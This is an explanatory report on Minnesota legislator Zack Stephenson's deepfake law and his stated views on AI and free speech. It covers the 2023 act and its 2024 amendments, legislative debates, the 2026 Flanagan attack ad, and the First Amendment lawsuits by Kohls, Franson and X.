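# Zack Stephenson's stated views on regulating AI, deepfakes and free speech

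## Who Stephenson is and what Minnesota's deepfake law prohibits

Zack Stephenson is a lawyer and state legislator from Coon Rapids, a suburb of Minneapolis, who steered Minnesota's 2023 law on deepfakes through the state House. A deepfake is audio, video or an image, made or altered by technical means, that realistically shows a person saying or doing something they did not. The law lets victims of fake nude or sexual images sue the people who spread them, and makes spreading those images a crime. It also makes it a crime to spread certain deepfakes to hurt a candidate or influence an election, and the free-speech dispute is about this election crime. Much of what Stephenson has said publicly about AI and speech was in defence of the law or later changes to it.

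Stephenson belongs to the Democratic-Farmer-Labor Party (DFL), Minnesota's affiliate of the Democratic Party. The Minnesota Legislative Reference Library's record *Zack Stephenson* lists him as an attorney who entered the House in 2019. He has worked as a prosecutor for Hennepin County, which includes Minneapolis, and the national Democratic Legislative Campaign Committee's 2026 campaign profile, *Zack Stephenson*, still described him as a prosecutor. House Democrats chose him as caucus leader in September 2025, after an assassin killed their previous leader, Melissa Hortman, that June. MPR News, in *House DFLers pick Stephenson for next leader following Melissa Hortman’s assassination* (2025), noted that he had led the Commerce Committee and had pushed bills to legalize marijuana and regulate social media apps.

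The DFL won the House in the election of November 3, 2026, with a projected majority of 77 to 57. Two days later the caucus chose Stephenson as the next Speaker, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Session Daily* (2026). When the new session opens on January 12, 2027, he will preside over one of the two chambers that would have to approve any change to the deepfake law.

### The election crime as passed in 2023

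The bill was HF1370, and Stephenson was its chief author in the House, the member who leads a bill through the chamber. An early version, which the Minnesota House of Representatives described as modelled on California and Texas laws, applied only in the 60 days before an election. By the time it passed, the period was 90 days. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 58--H.F.No. 1370*, the act as the governor signed it, a prosecutor had to prove that:

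1. the accused disseminated a deepfake, or made an agreement to disseminate one;
2. the accused knew, or reasonably should have known, that it was a deepfake;
3. the dissemination took place within 90 days before an election;
4. the person shown had not consented; and
5. the accused meant to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election.

To count as a deepfake under the law, an item must show speech or conduct that never happened and be "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it." A crude cartoon doesn't qualify. The item's production must also have depended substantially on technical means and not on someone's skill at impersonation, so a comedian who does a good impression of the governor commits no crime. The act does not mention artificial intelligence, and a convincing fake made by hand in photo-editing software counts as much as one from an AI video generator.

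Some other elements of the law are broader than they look. The person depicted need not be a candidate, so a deepfake of a bishop endorsing a candidate would qualify. A flattering deepfake would also qualify, because an intent to influence the result is enough. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone believed the deepfake or that it changed any votes. In *Minnesota Law Regulating Election-Related Deep Fakes 2024* (2024), a leaflet for the public, the Minnesota Secretary of State said the crime applies to anyone who "widely shares" a deepfake, but the statute does not require wide sharing. The 2023 text also had no exemption for satire, news reporting or labeled deepfakes. A journalist who broadcast a deepfake to debunk it would have to rely on having had no intent to influence the election.

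The ordinary maximum penalty is 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine. For someone who intends to cause violence or bodily harm, the act set a maximum of one year and $3,000. The legislature shortened the year to 364 days in the codified text, *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence an Election* (2023). The five years in prison and $10,000 reported in the press apply to someone with another conviction under the section in the previous five years. The attorney general, a county or city attorney, the person depicted or an injured candidate can also ask a court for an injunction. They can do so even before publication, against anyone they reasonably believe is about to break the law.

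### The sexual deepfake provisions

The rest of the act covers fake images of a person's intimate parts or of a person in a sexual act. These provisions apply all year, regardless of elections. The person must be identifiable, either from the image or from personal information posted with it. The person's consent to making the image or sharing it privately is not a defence in either a civil suit or a criminal case.

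A victim who sues must show that the defendant knew the victim had not consented to public dissemination. The court can award damages, including for mental anguish, plus any profit the defendant made, a civil penalty of up to $100,000, and legal fees. It can also order the defendant to stop and impose a fine of up to $1,000 for each day the defendant disobeys.

The criminal provision is easier to satisfy than the civil one on the question of consent. A prosecutor must show that the accused spread the image intentionally, but need only show that the accused reasonably should have known the person depicted had not consented. The basic offence is a gross misdemeanor. The maximum penalty rises to three years in prison and a $5,000 fine if any of seven aggravating factors is present, including intent to harass, intent to profit, and posting the image on a website. Since these images mostly spread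 online, the higher maximum will often apply.

Both provisions have exceptions for matters such as police investigations, medical treatment, scientific research and court proceedings. The sexual crime also has a clause protecting internet services from liability for what other people post. The election crime has neither the exceptions nor such a clause. The Minnesota House of Representatives' headline *New law criminalizes creating sex-related deep fake activity* is misleading, because making a deepfake and keeping it private is not an offence under any part of the act.

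### An almost unanimous vote

The House passed the bill 127-0 on March 30, 2023, as the Minnesota House of Representatives reported in *House passes plan to deep-six some deep fake activity*. The Senate passed it 64-1 on May 10. Nathan Wesenberg, a Republican, cast the only vote against it because he wanted a higher civil penalty, not because of free speech concerns, according to Ahmed (2023), in *Minnesota lawmakers pass bill to criminalize people who share political and sexual deepfake images*.

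LegiScan's *MN HF1370* (2023), a log of the bill's progress, also lists a much closer House vote, 71-57, on May 12. By then a committee of members from both chambers, including Stephenson, had written a first compromise text, published by the Minnesota Legislature, that added a design code requiring online businesses to put children's interests ahead of commercial ones. The House reconsidered, sent the bill back to the committee, and on May 16 passed a new version 131-0. The final act has no design code, so the 71-57 vote is poor evidence of opposition to the deepfake provisions.

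The Senate gave final approval the next day by a vote of 66-1, according to the Minnesota Senate's *Senate Bill Log* (2023). Governor Tim Walz signed the act on May 26, and it took effect on August 1, 2023.

### What changed in 2024

The following year, Stephenson sponsored HF3625, a bill to toughen the criminal law on election deepfakes. The House elections committee approved it on a split voice vote on February 21, 2024, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Lawmaker says 'aggressive' action needed to combat use of AI, deepfakes* (2024). The full House never voted on it. Plural Policy's legislative tracker, in *HF 3625* (2024), lists the bill's last action as a referral to another committee on March 4. Parts of it became law that May in HF4772, a large elections bill.

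The Minnesota Legislature replaced the old rule on when the crime applies, "within 90 days before an election", with two new periods. The first is the 90 days before a political party's nominating convention. The second begins when absentee voting starts before a presidential primary or before a state or local primary or general election. Accounts of this change differ, but the enacted text strikes out the old clause, and the 2025 edition of the statute, the Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, has the same wording.

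This shortened the window for general elections. In-person absentee voting starts on the 46th day before an election, according to *Laws 2026, Chapter 102*, a Senate staff summary (Stangl, 2026). The old rule would have applied from August 5 for the November 3, 2026 election, while the current one applied from September 18. However, the law now also covers the run-up to party conventions, which the 2023 text did not mention.

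The amendment also removed the phrase "reasonably should know." A prosecutor must now prove that the accused knew the item was a deepfake or acted "with reckless disregard about whether" it was one. Under the old wording, someone who shared a fake in good faith could be guilty if a reasonable person would have spotted it. Recklessness ordinarily means being aware of a serious risk that the item is fake and going ahead anyway. This change is probably the current law's most important protection for people who share clips they did not make.

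The recklessness wording and the absentee-voting period do not seem to have come from Stephenson's bill. The March 2024 text of the Minnesota Legislature's *HF 3625* (2024) kept "reasonably should know" and the 90-day period before every kind of election. A Minnesota Senate (2024) committee recommended both changes on March 27 as amendments to a separate Senate bill, along with an exemption for broadcasters. In its final form, the exemption protects stations and cable systems when federal law requires them to carry a candidate's advertisement.

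Descriptions of the amendment, including one by a federal appeals court, have missed the change in the knowledge requirement. In a February 2026 ruling on a challenge to the law, the Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota, wrote that the 2024 amendments "altered only the timing and penalty provisions of the statute" and that the timing change had expanded the prohibition. The enacted text contradicts the first statement and supports the second only for party conventions. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, reproduces much of the court's opinion in *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law*.

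Stephenson proposed the new penalties. A candidate for state or local office who is convicted of the election crime now forfeits the nomination or the office. A conviction also bars a person from appointment to fill a vacancy in that office, according to *CH 112*, another Senate staff summary (Erickson and Stangl, 2024). The penalty changes took effect on July 1, 2024. The section with the new windows and knowledge standard has no effective date of its own, but State and Federal Communications gave the date as August 1 in *Minnesota Bill Addressing Deep Fakes Passed Before Adjournment* (2024).

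| Proposal in HF3625 | Outcome in the 2024 law |
|---|---|
| Convicted candidates forfeit nomination or office | Enacted |
| Convicted people barred from certain appointments | Enacted |
| Courts may grant other equitable relief besides injunctions | Enacted |
| Law applies 90 days before a party nominating convention | Enacted |
| Law applies 90 days before each primary, special and general election | Dropped in favour of the absentee-voting period |
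| Second definition of a deepfake | Dropped |
| Clause preserving the rest of the section if a court strikes down part | Dropped |

The second definition would have widened the law considerably. It covered material so realistic that a reasonable person would get a "fundamentally and materially different understanding" of what someone said or did than they would from the unaltered original, which includes edited footage of real events. A speech cut so that a candidate seems to endorse the position they were attacking might have qualified, and campaign advertisements have used that kind of editing for decades. The legislature left the proposal out, so the 2023 definition still stands.

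### The First Amendment ideas behind the dispute

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech and has no general exception for lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about having received military honours. Governments can still punish fraud, defamation and perjury, where a falsehood causes a legally recognised harm. Campaign speech gets especially strong protection, partly because opponents can answer a false claim and partly because a government that punishes political lies must first decide which claims are false. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014) the Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota ban on false statements about ballot questions, even though it applied only to people who knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

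When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test. The state must show that the law serves a compelling purpose and is narrowly tailored, meaning that it restricts no more speech than the purpose requires. Protecting elections from deception may well be a compelling purpose. Narrow tailoring is harder to show, because a court will ask whether a milder measure, such as a required label or a public correction, would be enough. The realism test, time window, intent requirement and recklessness standard all help the state because each narrows the range of speech the law restricts.

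A law can also fail because it is too vague. People must be able to tell in advance what is criminal, and courts apply this requirement more strictly to laws that affect speech. An opponent of Minnesota's law might ask how anyone can know whether a "reasonable person" would believe a video, or where commenting on an election ends and intending to influence it begins. This uncertainty can produce a chilling effect, in which people avoid saying things they have a right to say because they don't want to risk prosecution. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2024), which brought the court challenge, wrote in its complaint that the statute attaches criminal penalties to "the mere dissemination" of certain AI-generated political content. That summary leaves out the requirements of knowledge and lack of consent, but someone deciding whether to share a clip may have an equally incomplete understanding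 of the law.

In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected parody by holding that a public figure could not collect damages for emotional distress over a crude mock advertisement that no one could reasonably have taken as fact. The realism test follows similar logic, and the Eighth Circuit used it to conclude that videos labelled as parody are not deepfakes under the election law. The sexual deepfake provisions, by contrast, imply that a labelled fake can still be a deepfake, because the civil provision's exception for matters of public interest applies only if the person sharing the image clearly identifies it as a deepfake.

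## Stephenson's case for the law and his answers to other legislators

Stephenson first made the case for HF1370 to the House elections committee in February 2023. He told members that people could use AI to make lifelike recordings of things that never happened, and warned about fake sexual videos and fake political content. He then told them that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had written everything he had said so far from a one-sentence prompt. According to the Star Tribune's *Minnesota legislators want to crack down on 'deep fake' disinformation* (2023), he wanted to demonstrate "the advanced nature of artificial technology." The committee's DFL chair, Mike Freiberg, thanked him for his "unsettling testimony."

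Stephenson read out a ChatGPT speech again on March 30, when the full House debated the bill. Saadeh's *MN House Passes HF1370* gives the fullest account of that debate and marks which lines were the chatbot's. Stephenson said his legislative assistant had supplied the prompt, and that the result illustrated "how far artificial intelligence is coming." Paul Torkelson, a Republican, asked whether House rules forbade a ChatGPT speech. They did not, and he congratulated Stephenson on "his best speech of the year." In May, Erin Maye Quade, the bill's DFL sponsor in the Senate, read out a ChatGPT speech of her own, according to *Bill regulating 'deepfake' technology passes Minnesota Senate* (Faircloth, 2023).

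The demonstration showed that a chatbot could write a speech that legislators took for a colleague's. It was weaker evidence for the bill, because the bill covered recordings and images but not text, and politicians often read out speeches that other people wrote. Pam Altendorf, a Republican on the committee, gave a more relevant example in remarks the Star Tribune printed. She described a video in which software copied a person's voice after listening for 20 or 30 seconds.

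The ChatGPT speech also makes Stephenson easy to misquote. ChatGPT wrote the lines about "convincing fake news or propaganda" and "undermining the integrity of our democratic process," and it described sexual deepfakes as "a serious violation of privacy." The Minnesota Legislature's *Can deep fakes be regulated*, from the House's news service, printed the first two lines as Stephenson's without mentioning the chatbot. FOX 9's *‘Deep fakes’ law will make image-altering distribution illegal without consent in Minnesota* attributed a version of the floor speech to him before explaining where it came from.

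Stephenson chose to read this text both times, so he presumably agreed with its general message, but it is poor evidence of his exact views. For example, the speech lists free speech among the things that deepfakes affect, but when Stephenson spoke for himself in committee, he treated free speech as a reason to limit the bill.

### Harm, rebuttal and the time window

According to ChatGPT's text, victims of sexual deepfakes often learn that a fake exists only after it has spread widely online. The Minnesota Legislature's *HF 1370* (2023), in the version before the House on March 30, addresses this by starting the time limit for a lawsuit only when the victim discovers the dissemination.

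Stephenson told the committee that he had consulted House Research, the chamber's nonpartisan research staff, and that Minnesota's existing law on sharing intimate images probably did not cover fakes. The Star Tribune reported that people in Minnesota had already used deepfake technology to spread realistic fake sexual images. Maye Quade later told the Senate that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic.

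The case for the election crime was more speculative in 2023. The Star Tribune noted that deepfake videos had not yet become a major problem in state or national elections. Republican Walter Hudson praised the bill on the House floor for getting ahead of the technology, since legislatures usually react to problems after they appear.

Stephenson told the committee that the election crime was "a free speech issue" and that any restrictions had to be "narrowly tailored." He argued that the crime was needed because, if someone releases a deepfake right before an election, there isn't "the time to discover the deep fake and rebut it." The crime should therefore apply only in the period before an election, though he said there was nothing special about the draft's 60 days.

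A candidate with only two days to respond may not have time to produce the original footage or get reporters to investigate, as a candidate with two months could. Better technology strengthens the argument. Manjeet Rege, who directs an AI centre at the University of St. Thomas in Minnesota, said in CBS News' *Peggy Flanagan slams ad for using "AI deepfake"* that even experts now need a while to tell real from fake. But the argument weakens as legislators lengthen the window. It also has little to do with sexual deepfakes, because proving that an image is fake does not undo the humiliation, so those provisions have no window.

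Prosecution may also be no faster than a rebuttal. In a 2024 leaflet, the Minnesota Secretary of State warned that an investigation could take longer than the time left before an election, and advised officials to answer false information about how to vote by telling the public the facts. The criminal penalty therefore helps mainly by deterring people. A candidate who needs a deepfake taken down before polling day would have to ask a court for an injunction.

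### Torkelson's worry about early attack ads

Torkelson thought 60 days might be too short. He told the committee that once a candidate has declared or won a party's endorsement, the other side often spends heavily on negative ads to set the public's impression of that candidate. He thought someone might well use a deepfake in those early ads. Stephenson answered with his argument about rebuttal time.

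Stephenson's answer to Torkelson is good if voters who learn that a video is fake also drop the impression it gave them. If that impression lasts, having months to correct it helps less, and Torkelson was right to worry. Neither man's reported remarks include evidence on whether it lasts.

By March 6 the bill's window had grown to 90 days, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *H. F. No. 1370* (2023). The document does not record who proposed the change, so it is unclear whether it was a concession to Torkelson. The longer window was harder to defend on Stephenson's reasoning, because three months leaves a lot of time to expose a fake.

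### Still images and the "clear standard"

On the House floor, Republicans raised the opposite concern, that the election crime might cover too much. Anne Neu Brindley supported the bill but proposed an amendment to treat print material differently, defining it as electronic images or photographs made with photo-editing software. The bill's definition of a deepfake depended on "speech or conduct," and she argued that conduct can be hard to infer from a photograph. She said existing electioneering rules were clear enough for people to know whether they were complying.

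Harry Niska, another Republican, backed the amendment because he believed people engaged in political speech need certainty about what is legal, and because he feared that campaigns would use lawsuits or prosecutions as an election tool. He also said that political speech is sometimes "catchy and provocative" and that the state does not get to decide which of it is legitimate.

Stephenson acknowledged that Neu Brindley had raised "important questions," but he said the bill already had "a clear standard," which was whether an item appears authentically to show someone doing or saying something they did not. He also objected that the amendment would leave people harmed by fake images "without any opportunity for redress." The House rejected the amendment, the only one offered.

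His point about redress was the stronger of the two. A still image can plainly show conduct, as a faked photograph of a candidate burning a flag would. His claim about clarity is harder to accept, because "appears to authentically depict" does not specify whether the item must seem authentic to an expert, a careful viewer or someone scrolling past on a phone.

Six weeks later, the conference committee on which Stephenson sat replaced the wording he had defended. The Minnesota Legislature's *Conference Committee Report on H. F. No. 1370* (2023) contains the current realism test, which specifies that a reasonable person's belief is what counts. But the test still covers photographs, and reasonable people can disagree about a particular picture, so it is not the bright line that Niska wanted.

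### The 2024 robocall and the penalty for candidates

Before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received a robocall in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. At the hearing on HF3625 that February, Stephenson said the presidential election had shown "pretty dramatically" why Minnesota needed to be aggressive. "Deepfakes are here, people are doing them," he said. The Minnesota House of Representatives reported his remarks alongside its account of the call.

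The robocall showed that someone would use the technology in a campaign. MPR News' *From deep fakes to swatting, Minnesota lawmakers confront emerging threats they face* (2024) reports that the fake came to light quickly, so it gave less support to the argument about rebuttal time. Such a call might also have fallen under another Minnesota law, which, according to the Minnesota Secretary of State's leaflet, makes it a crime to mislead people about who can vote, or how, when and where, in order to stop them voting. Steve Simon, the secretary of state, supported Stephenson's bill but knew of no similar call in Minnesota.

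Republicans complained that the legislature was toughening an untested law. Senator Andrew Mathews wanted to see how it worked over an election cycle first. He also said the Senate version of the 2024 bill was "veering a lot closer to First Amendment issues," as quoted in KSTP's *Lawmakers already looking to strengthen new deepfake law*. Maye Quade replied that she did not want to find holes in the law after the 2024 election. Stephenson's remarks about the presidential campaign suggested a similar concern. Melissa Hortman, then the DFL Speaker, favoured action but expected deepfakes to be "very difficult to control" and said voters would need to avoid being "patsies."

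Mathews had a reasonable point about evidence, since legislators could not yet know whether the existing penalties deterred anyone. But waiting was also risky, because if the law had a serious gap, they would have discovered it during a presidential election, when it was too late to fix.

Torkelson, who had voiced concern in 2023 that the law might start too late, now thought the penalties went too far. He proposed an amendment to delete the enhanced penalties, including forfeiture of a nomination or office, but it failed. He said that "taking people off a ballot is weaponizing this" in a way he believed members had not contemplated the year before. Stephenson replied, in the Minnesota House of Representatives' paraphrase, that a candidate who knowingly uses illegal behaviour to win office needs to be treated harshly.

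That reply is sensible, because a $1,000 fine may not deter someone who expects a deepfake to win them an election, whereas losing the office takes away what they gained. But Stephenson was defending the penalty for knowing offenders, and his bill kept the "reasonably should know" standard, so a merely careless candidate could also have lost the office. The recklessness standard in the enacted law is closer to the case he described, though it can still cover a candidate who did not know that the item was fake.

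The Minnesota Legislature's March 2024 text of the bill also extended an existing forfeiture rule to deepfakes that someone else spread with the candidate's "knowledge, consent, or connivance." This makes it harder for a candidate to avoid forfeiture by having an aide spread the deepfake. The change does not address Torkelson's objection that a court would be undoing the voters' choice.

### The 2026 attack ad against Peggy Flanagan

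The 2026 US Senate race produced a case much like the one Torkelson had described in 2023. Lieutenant Governor Peggy Flanagan and Congresswoman Angie Craig were competing for the DFL nomination. The party convention endorsed Flanagan on May 30, MPR News reported in *Flanagan wins DFL Senate endorsement but faces primary challenge* (2026). That weekend, North Star Dawn, an independent political action committee supporting Craig, began airing an attack ad, according to the Miami Herald's *The DFL backed Flanagan for Senate, but the money's on Craig*.

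By June 4, Flanagan was publicly objecting to what she called an AI deepfake in an attack ad (Selvig, 2026, *Flanagan criticizes attack ad which claims include an AI deepfake*). The ad included a manipulated photo of her with her hand out in front of a pile of money.

The election crime did not apply on June 4. The window before the DFL convention had closed, and the next one opened nearly four weeks after that, on June 26, when absentee voting began for the August 11 primary, according to the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Voting in the Primary Election Begins June 26* (2026). Any broadcasts during the convention weekend are a borderline case, since the statute refers to the period *before* a convention.

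Audacy's *Lt. Gov. and US Senate candidate Peggy Flanagan criticizing attack ad* (2026) cited the repealed rule, which covered the 90 days before an election, and noted that the primary was 68 days away. CBS News gave the current time windows.

The outcome depends heavily on which version of the rule one applies. The table counts back from the August 11 primary and leaves out the separate convention windows. The first two rows assume that a primary counted as an "election," which those versions did not specify.

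| Version of the rule | Window before the primary opens | Does it include June 4? |
|---|---|---|
| Original 2023 bill: 60 days before an election | June 12 | No |
| 2023 act: 90 days before an election | May 13 | Yes |
| Stephenson's 2024 bill: 90 days before a primary | May 13 | Yes |
| Maye Quade's 2024 bill, as KSTP described it: 30 days before a primary | July 12 | No |
| Current law: from the start of absentee voting | June 26 | No |

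Stephenson's own 2024 proposal would therefore have closed the gap. The absentee-voting rule that replaced it still fits his argument about rebuttal, because no correction can help once a person has voted. MPR News (2026) reported that North Star Dawn was still airing hundreds of commercials a week in mid-July, which was inside the new window. Any commercials that used the disputed image would have met the timing requirement, but it is unclear from the report whether any did.

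Even if the dates had fit the law, a prosecutor would have had to prove that the picture was realistic enough. Jerid Kurtz, the committee's spokesperson, called Flanagan's allegation baseless. Blois Olson, a political analyst, told Audacy that the ad animated a picture from Flanagan's own campaign, much as campaigns have done for years. He considered a deepfake to be something like a radio ad that used a clone of her voice to say words she never said.

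This is the grey area that Neu Brindley had raised. One viewer might believe the picture showed actual conduct, with Flanagan really posing beside a heap of cash, while another might take it as a standard visual joke about campaign donations.

The ad supports Torkelson's worry about timing. The attack began as soon as Flanagan had her party's endorsement, and the law did not apply, although the attackers were supporting another Democrat rather than the opposing party. The outcome was more consistent with Stephenson's argument about harm. Flanagan disputed the image within days and had almost ten weeks before the primary to make her case. She won by a landslide, according to Axios' *GOP finds its next progressive target in Minnesota* (2026). Her victory does not prove that the rebuttal worked, because the ad may never have moved many votes.

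The dispute over the ad also bears on Niska's fear that campaigns would use the law as an election tool. Olson wondered whether the accusation would make people watch the ad two or three times, and Craig's campaign said that Flanagan was trying to distract from corporate donations. FOX 9's *New era of AI in political ads raises concerns over deepfakes* reported that Flanagan's campaign said it was considering legal options. It also reported that dozens of DFL legislators had condemned AI deepfakes in political advertising, but it named none of them and did not quote Stephenson, so it is not evidence of what he thought about the ad.

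### The Schwarze text message

Two months earlier, a campaign text message had raised the reverse problem. It attacked Adam Schwarze, a Republican candidate for the same Senate seat, with what appeared to be an AI image of him beside Nikki Haley, the former US ambassador to the United Nations. FOX 9's *AI campaign text sparks deepfake law questions in Minnesota* (2026) covered the dispute on April 16. Republicans endorsed Schwarze at their Duluth convention on May 29, according to MPR News' *Democrats reconvene in Rochester to endorse for Senate, auditor* (2026). The text was therefore sent well within the 90 days before the convention, and the question was whether the image was realistic.

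"A couple of legislators" who had worked to pass the law told FOX 9 that the image was more like a cartoonist's caricature and fell outside the ban. FOX 9 did not name them, so their reading cannot be attributed to Stephenson. He would have been an obvious person to ask, but so would Maye Quade or Eric Lucero, a Republican who co-sponsored the Senate bill.

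## Parody, satire and the lawsuits against the law

The legislators who compared the Schwarze image to a caricature were applying the realism test, which is also the state's main answer to the claim that the law bans satire. The state argues that the election crime needs no parody exemption because something no reasonable person would believe is not a deepfake.

That works well for cartoons and obviously absurd videos, but less well for satire that puts ridiculous words into a convincing copy of a politician's voice. A listener may find the voice completely realistic but think the politician could never have said the words, and the statute does not specify which impression counts.

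Stephenson does not appear to have commented publicly on parody or on either of the two lawsuits challenging the law's ban on election deepfakes. His closest remark came in 2023, when he said the bill had "a clear standard," but he was talking about still images. Attorney General Keith Ellison's office, which has to defend state laws in court, has argued that the law contains limits that protect satire and parody, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. In the same report, Erin Maye Quade, the law's Senate author, called it "clear and precise."

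### The Harris video

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts conservative political videos as "Mr Reagan," published a mock campaign ad for Vice President Kamala Harris. An AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire" and said that anyone who criticised her was sexist and racist. Kohls titled it "Kamala Harris Ad PARODY" on YouTube but put no such label in the video itself, according to the *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026) filed by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. They say the video was viewed more than 100 million times.

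Much of that audience never saw the title, because Elon Musk shared the video on X, the social network he owns, without the parody label. The next day Mary Franson, a Republican member of the Minnesota House, reshared Musk's post, also without a label.

Kohls and Franson sued Ellison and the attorney for Franson's home county that September. Nobody had threatened to prosecute either of them. They argued that the law's election provision violated the First Amendment and was too vague. In October they asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the state from enforcing it while the case continued.

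Ellison replied that the law did not cover parody. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2024) answered in a reply brief that AI parodies are realistic in exactly the sense the statute describes. It added that the intent requirement does not protect satirists, because every political commentator hopes to hurt a candidate or influence an election.

The point about intent is a good one, and the knowledge requirement doesn't help satirists either, because it protects people who share a fake after being fooled by it. Someone who shares a clip because they get the joke knows it is fake. If they also want the candidate to lose, and they post it during the time window without the candidate's consent, only the realism test could prevent a conviction.

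The plaintiffs' opening motion relied on *281 Care Committee v. Arneson*, the Eighth Circuit's 2014 decision on ballot-question falsehoods. The court applied strict scrutiny and reasoned that the usual remedy for a false political claim is to answer it. A ban on realistic fake recordings is narrower, because people can still tell the same lie in words. Stephenson's argument about last-minute deepfakes also responds directly to the court's reasoning, since an answer that arrives after the vote is no use. But under strict scrutiny the state has to prove that answers come too late.

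### Why the judge refused to block the law

Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota denied the plaintiffs' request for a preliminary injunction on January 10, 2025 (*Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). She did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

Provinzino began with standing, the rule that a person who sues must show a real or imminent injury of their own. Kohls could show one only if the law arguably covered his videos. She relied on the Supreme Court's description of parody as speech that nobody could reasonably interpret as stating actual facts, and concluded that the realism test "categorically excludes constitutional parody." Kohls had labelled his videos "PARODY" and added a notice that sound or visuals had been significantly edited or digitally generated. In her view, no reasonable person would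 believe videos labelled this way, so the law did not apply to him and he had no standing.

Franson's posts were harder to judge. She had also shared a picture of Governor Tim Walz waving so hard that his forearms flew off. Provinzino was confident that the picture would deceive nobody, but considered the unlabelled Harris video "a closer call." The state argued that the video was too implausible to believe even without a label, but Provinzino disagreed, partly because words that seem absurd on paper can be persuasive in a realistic voice. She also noted that Senator Amy Klobuchar and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had treated Musk's unlabelled post as realistic. The law arguably covered what Franson had done, so she could sue.

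Franson then lost because she had waited too long. A preliminary injunction is for urgent harm, and she had asked for one more than 16 months after Walz signed the law. She said she had not realised how broad the law was until July 29, 2024, when she saw a warning about deepfakes from another state representative, whom the order does not name. Provinzino found this hard to accept because Franson had voted for the bill. Provinzino also refused the injunction because that vote made the harm partly self-inflicted.

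Delay is a fair reason to doubt that Franson urgently needed protection, but it doesn't affect whether the law violates the First Amendment. Provinzino wrote that a decision on Franson's constitutional claims "will eventually be made." *Kohls v. Ellison*, a summary by States United, which represented Ellison without charge in the appeal, is a little too reassuring on parody. It describes the judge as holding that the law does not apply to clearly unbelievable content "such as parody or satire," but leaves out that she thought it might apply to the same parody without its label.

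Provinzino also excluded one of the state's two expert declarations that day. Ellison had filed both, and each concluded that more speech was not enough to counteract deepfakes. The excluded declaration was by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford communication professor, who had used ChatGPT to help write it and had not noticed that it contained invented citations, according to *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), the page on the case by the lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. The exclusion made no difference to the injunction, but the state will need evidence on the same question if a court ever tests Stephenson's claim that victims cannot rebut a late deepfake.

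### The appeal

The Eighth Circuit upheld the decision on February 9, 2026. Chief Judge Steven Colloton wrote that Kohls's videos, "labeled as parodies, are not deep fakes under the statute." Kohls had also argued that the law would deter others from sharing his work and reduce his income. The court answered that X users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times, and that Kohls had no evidence that the law had deterred anyone, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy.

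The court agreed that Franson had standing and that her delay justified refusing the injunction. It rejected her argument that the delay should be counted from the 2024 amendments. Its mistake about the knowledge requirement, which Provinzino had described correctly, probably did not affect the result, because the change narrowed the law and so gave Franson nothing new to challenge.

The plaintiffs' lawyers said they had appealed to get guidance on the constitutional question. Colloton replied that the court "does not sit to dispense guidance" on matters it did not need to decide. He pointed out that the lower court could probably have reached a final decision in the year the appeal had taken if both sides had not agreed to pause the case.

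In March, Kohls and Franson asked all the court's active judges to rehear the case. They argued that the three-judge panel had created an exception for labelled parody that is not in the statute. They also argued that Kohls needed to show only that the law *arguably* covered his video, but the panel had instead decided that it didn't. The court refused in April without giving a reason, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. The case went back to the district court, which is holding it for possible coordination with X's lawsuit.

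### What this means for people who share satire

The plaintiffs are right that the statute has no exception for labels, but the panel's reading is still reasonable. Whether someone believes a video depends on what they see with it, and a YouTube viewer sees the title. But the title is not part of the video file, so the same video can be lawful on Kohls's page and possibly criminal on Franson's.

Both courts held only that the law arguably covered Franson's post. That is enough to let her sue, but it is much less than a prosecutor would have to prove, and neither court found that she had broken the law. Anyone who shares a realistic political parody in Minnesota during the time window is safest adding their own label.

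The law professor Eric Goldman drew a similar conclusion from the January 2025 order. In his blog post *Court Denies Preliminary Injunction Against Minnesota’s Anti-“Deepfakes” Law*, he described the statute as effectively a mandatory disclosure law that allows any content labelled "parody," whether or not it is parody. He also asked whether compulsory labelling would raise its own constitutional problems.

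If Goldman is right, the reading that protects satirists also leaves a large loophole. Someone could make a deceptive deepfake, put "parody" in the title and wait for others to repost it without the title. Reposters who believed it would lack the knowledge needed for the crime, and its maker would point to the label. A court might disregard an obviously insincere label, but neither ruling addresses that.

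Satirists also have less certainty than the federal rulings suggest, because Minnesota's courts have the final say on what the law means and would hear any prosecution under it.

### X's lawsuit and the question of platforms

X sued Ellison in April 2025, arguing that the law was unconstitutional and vague, and that it conflicted with Section 230, the 1996 federal provision that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. In its complaint, X predicted that the threat of criminal penalties would lead platforms to remove anything doubtful, resulting in "blanket censorship, including of fully protected, core political speech," The Minnesota Star Tribune reported.

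Minnesota's act, as passed, gives internet service and similar providers immunity only for the crime of spreading sexual deepfakes. A platform accused of the election crime would therefore have to rely on Section 230 or argue that it lacked the required knowledge or intent. When the bill had its first hearing in 2023, the Minnesota Legislature's news service reported that it would establish immunity for these providers, but didn't specify which offences this covered.

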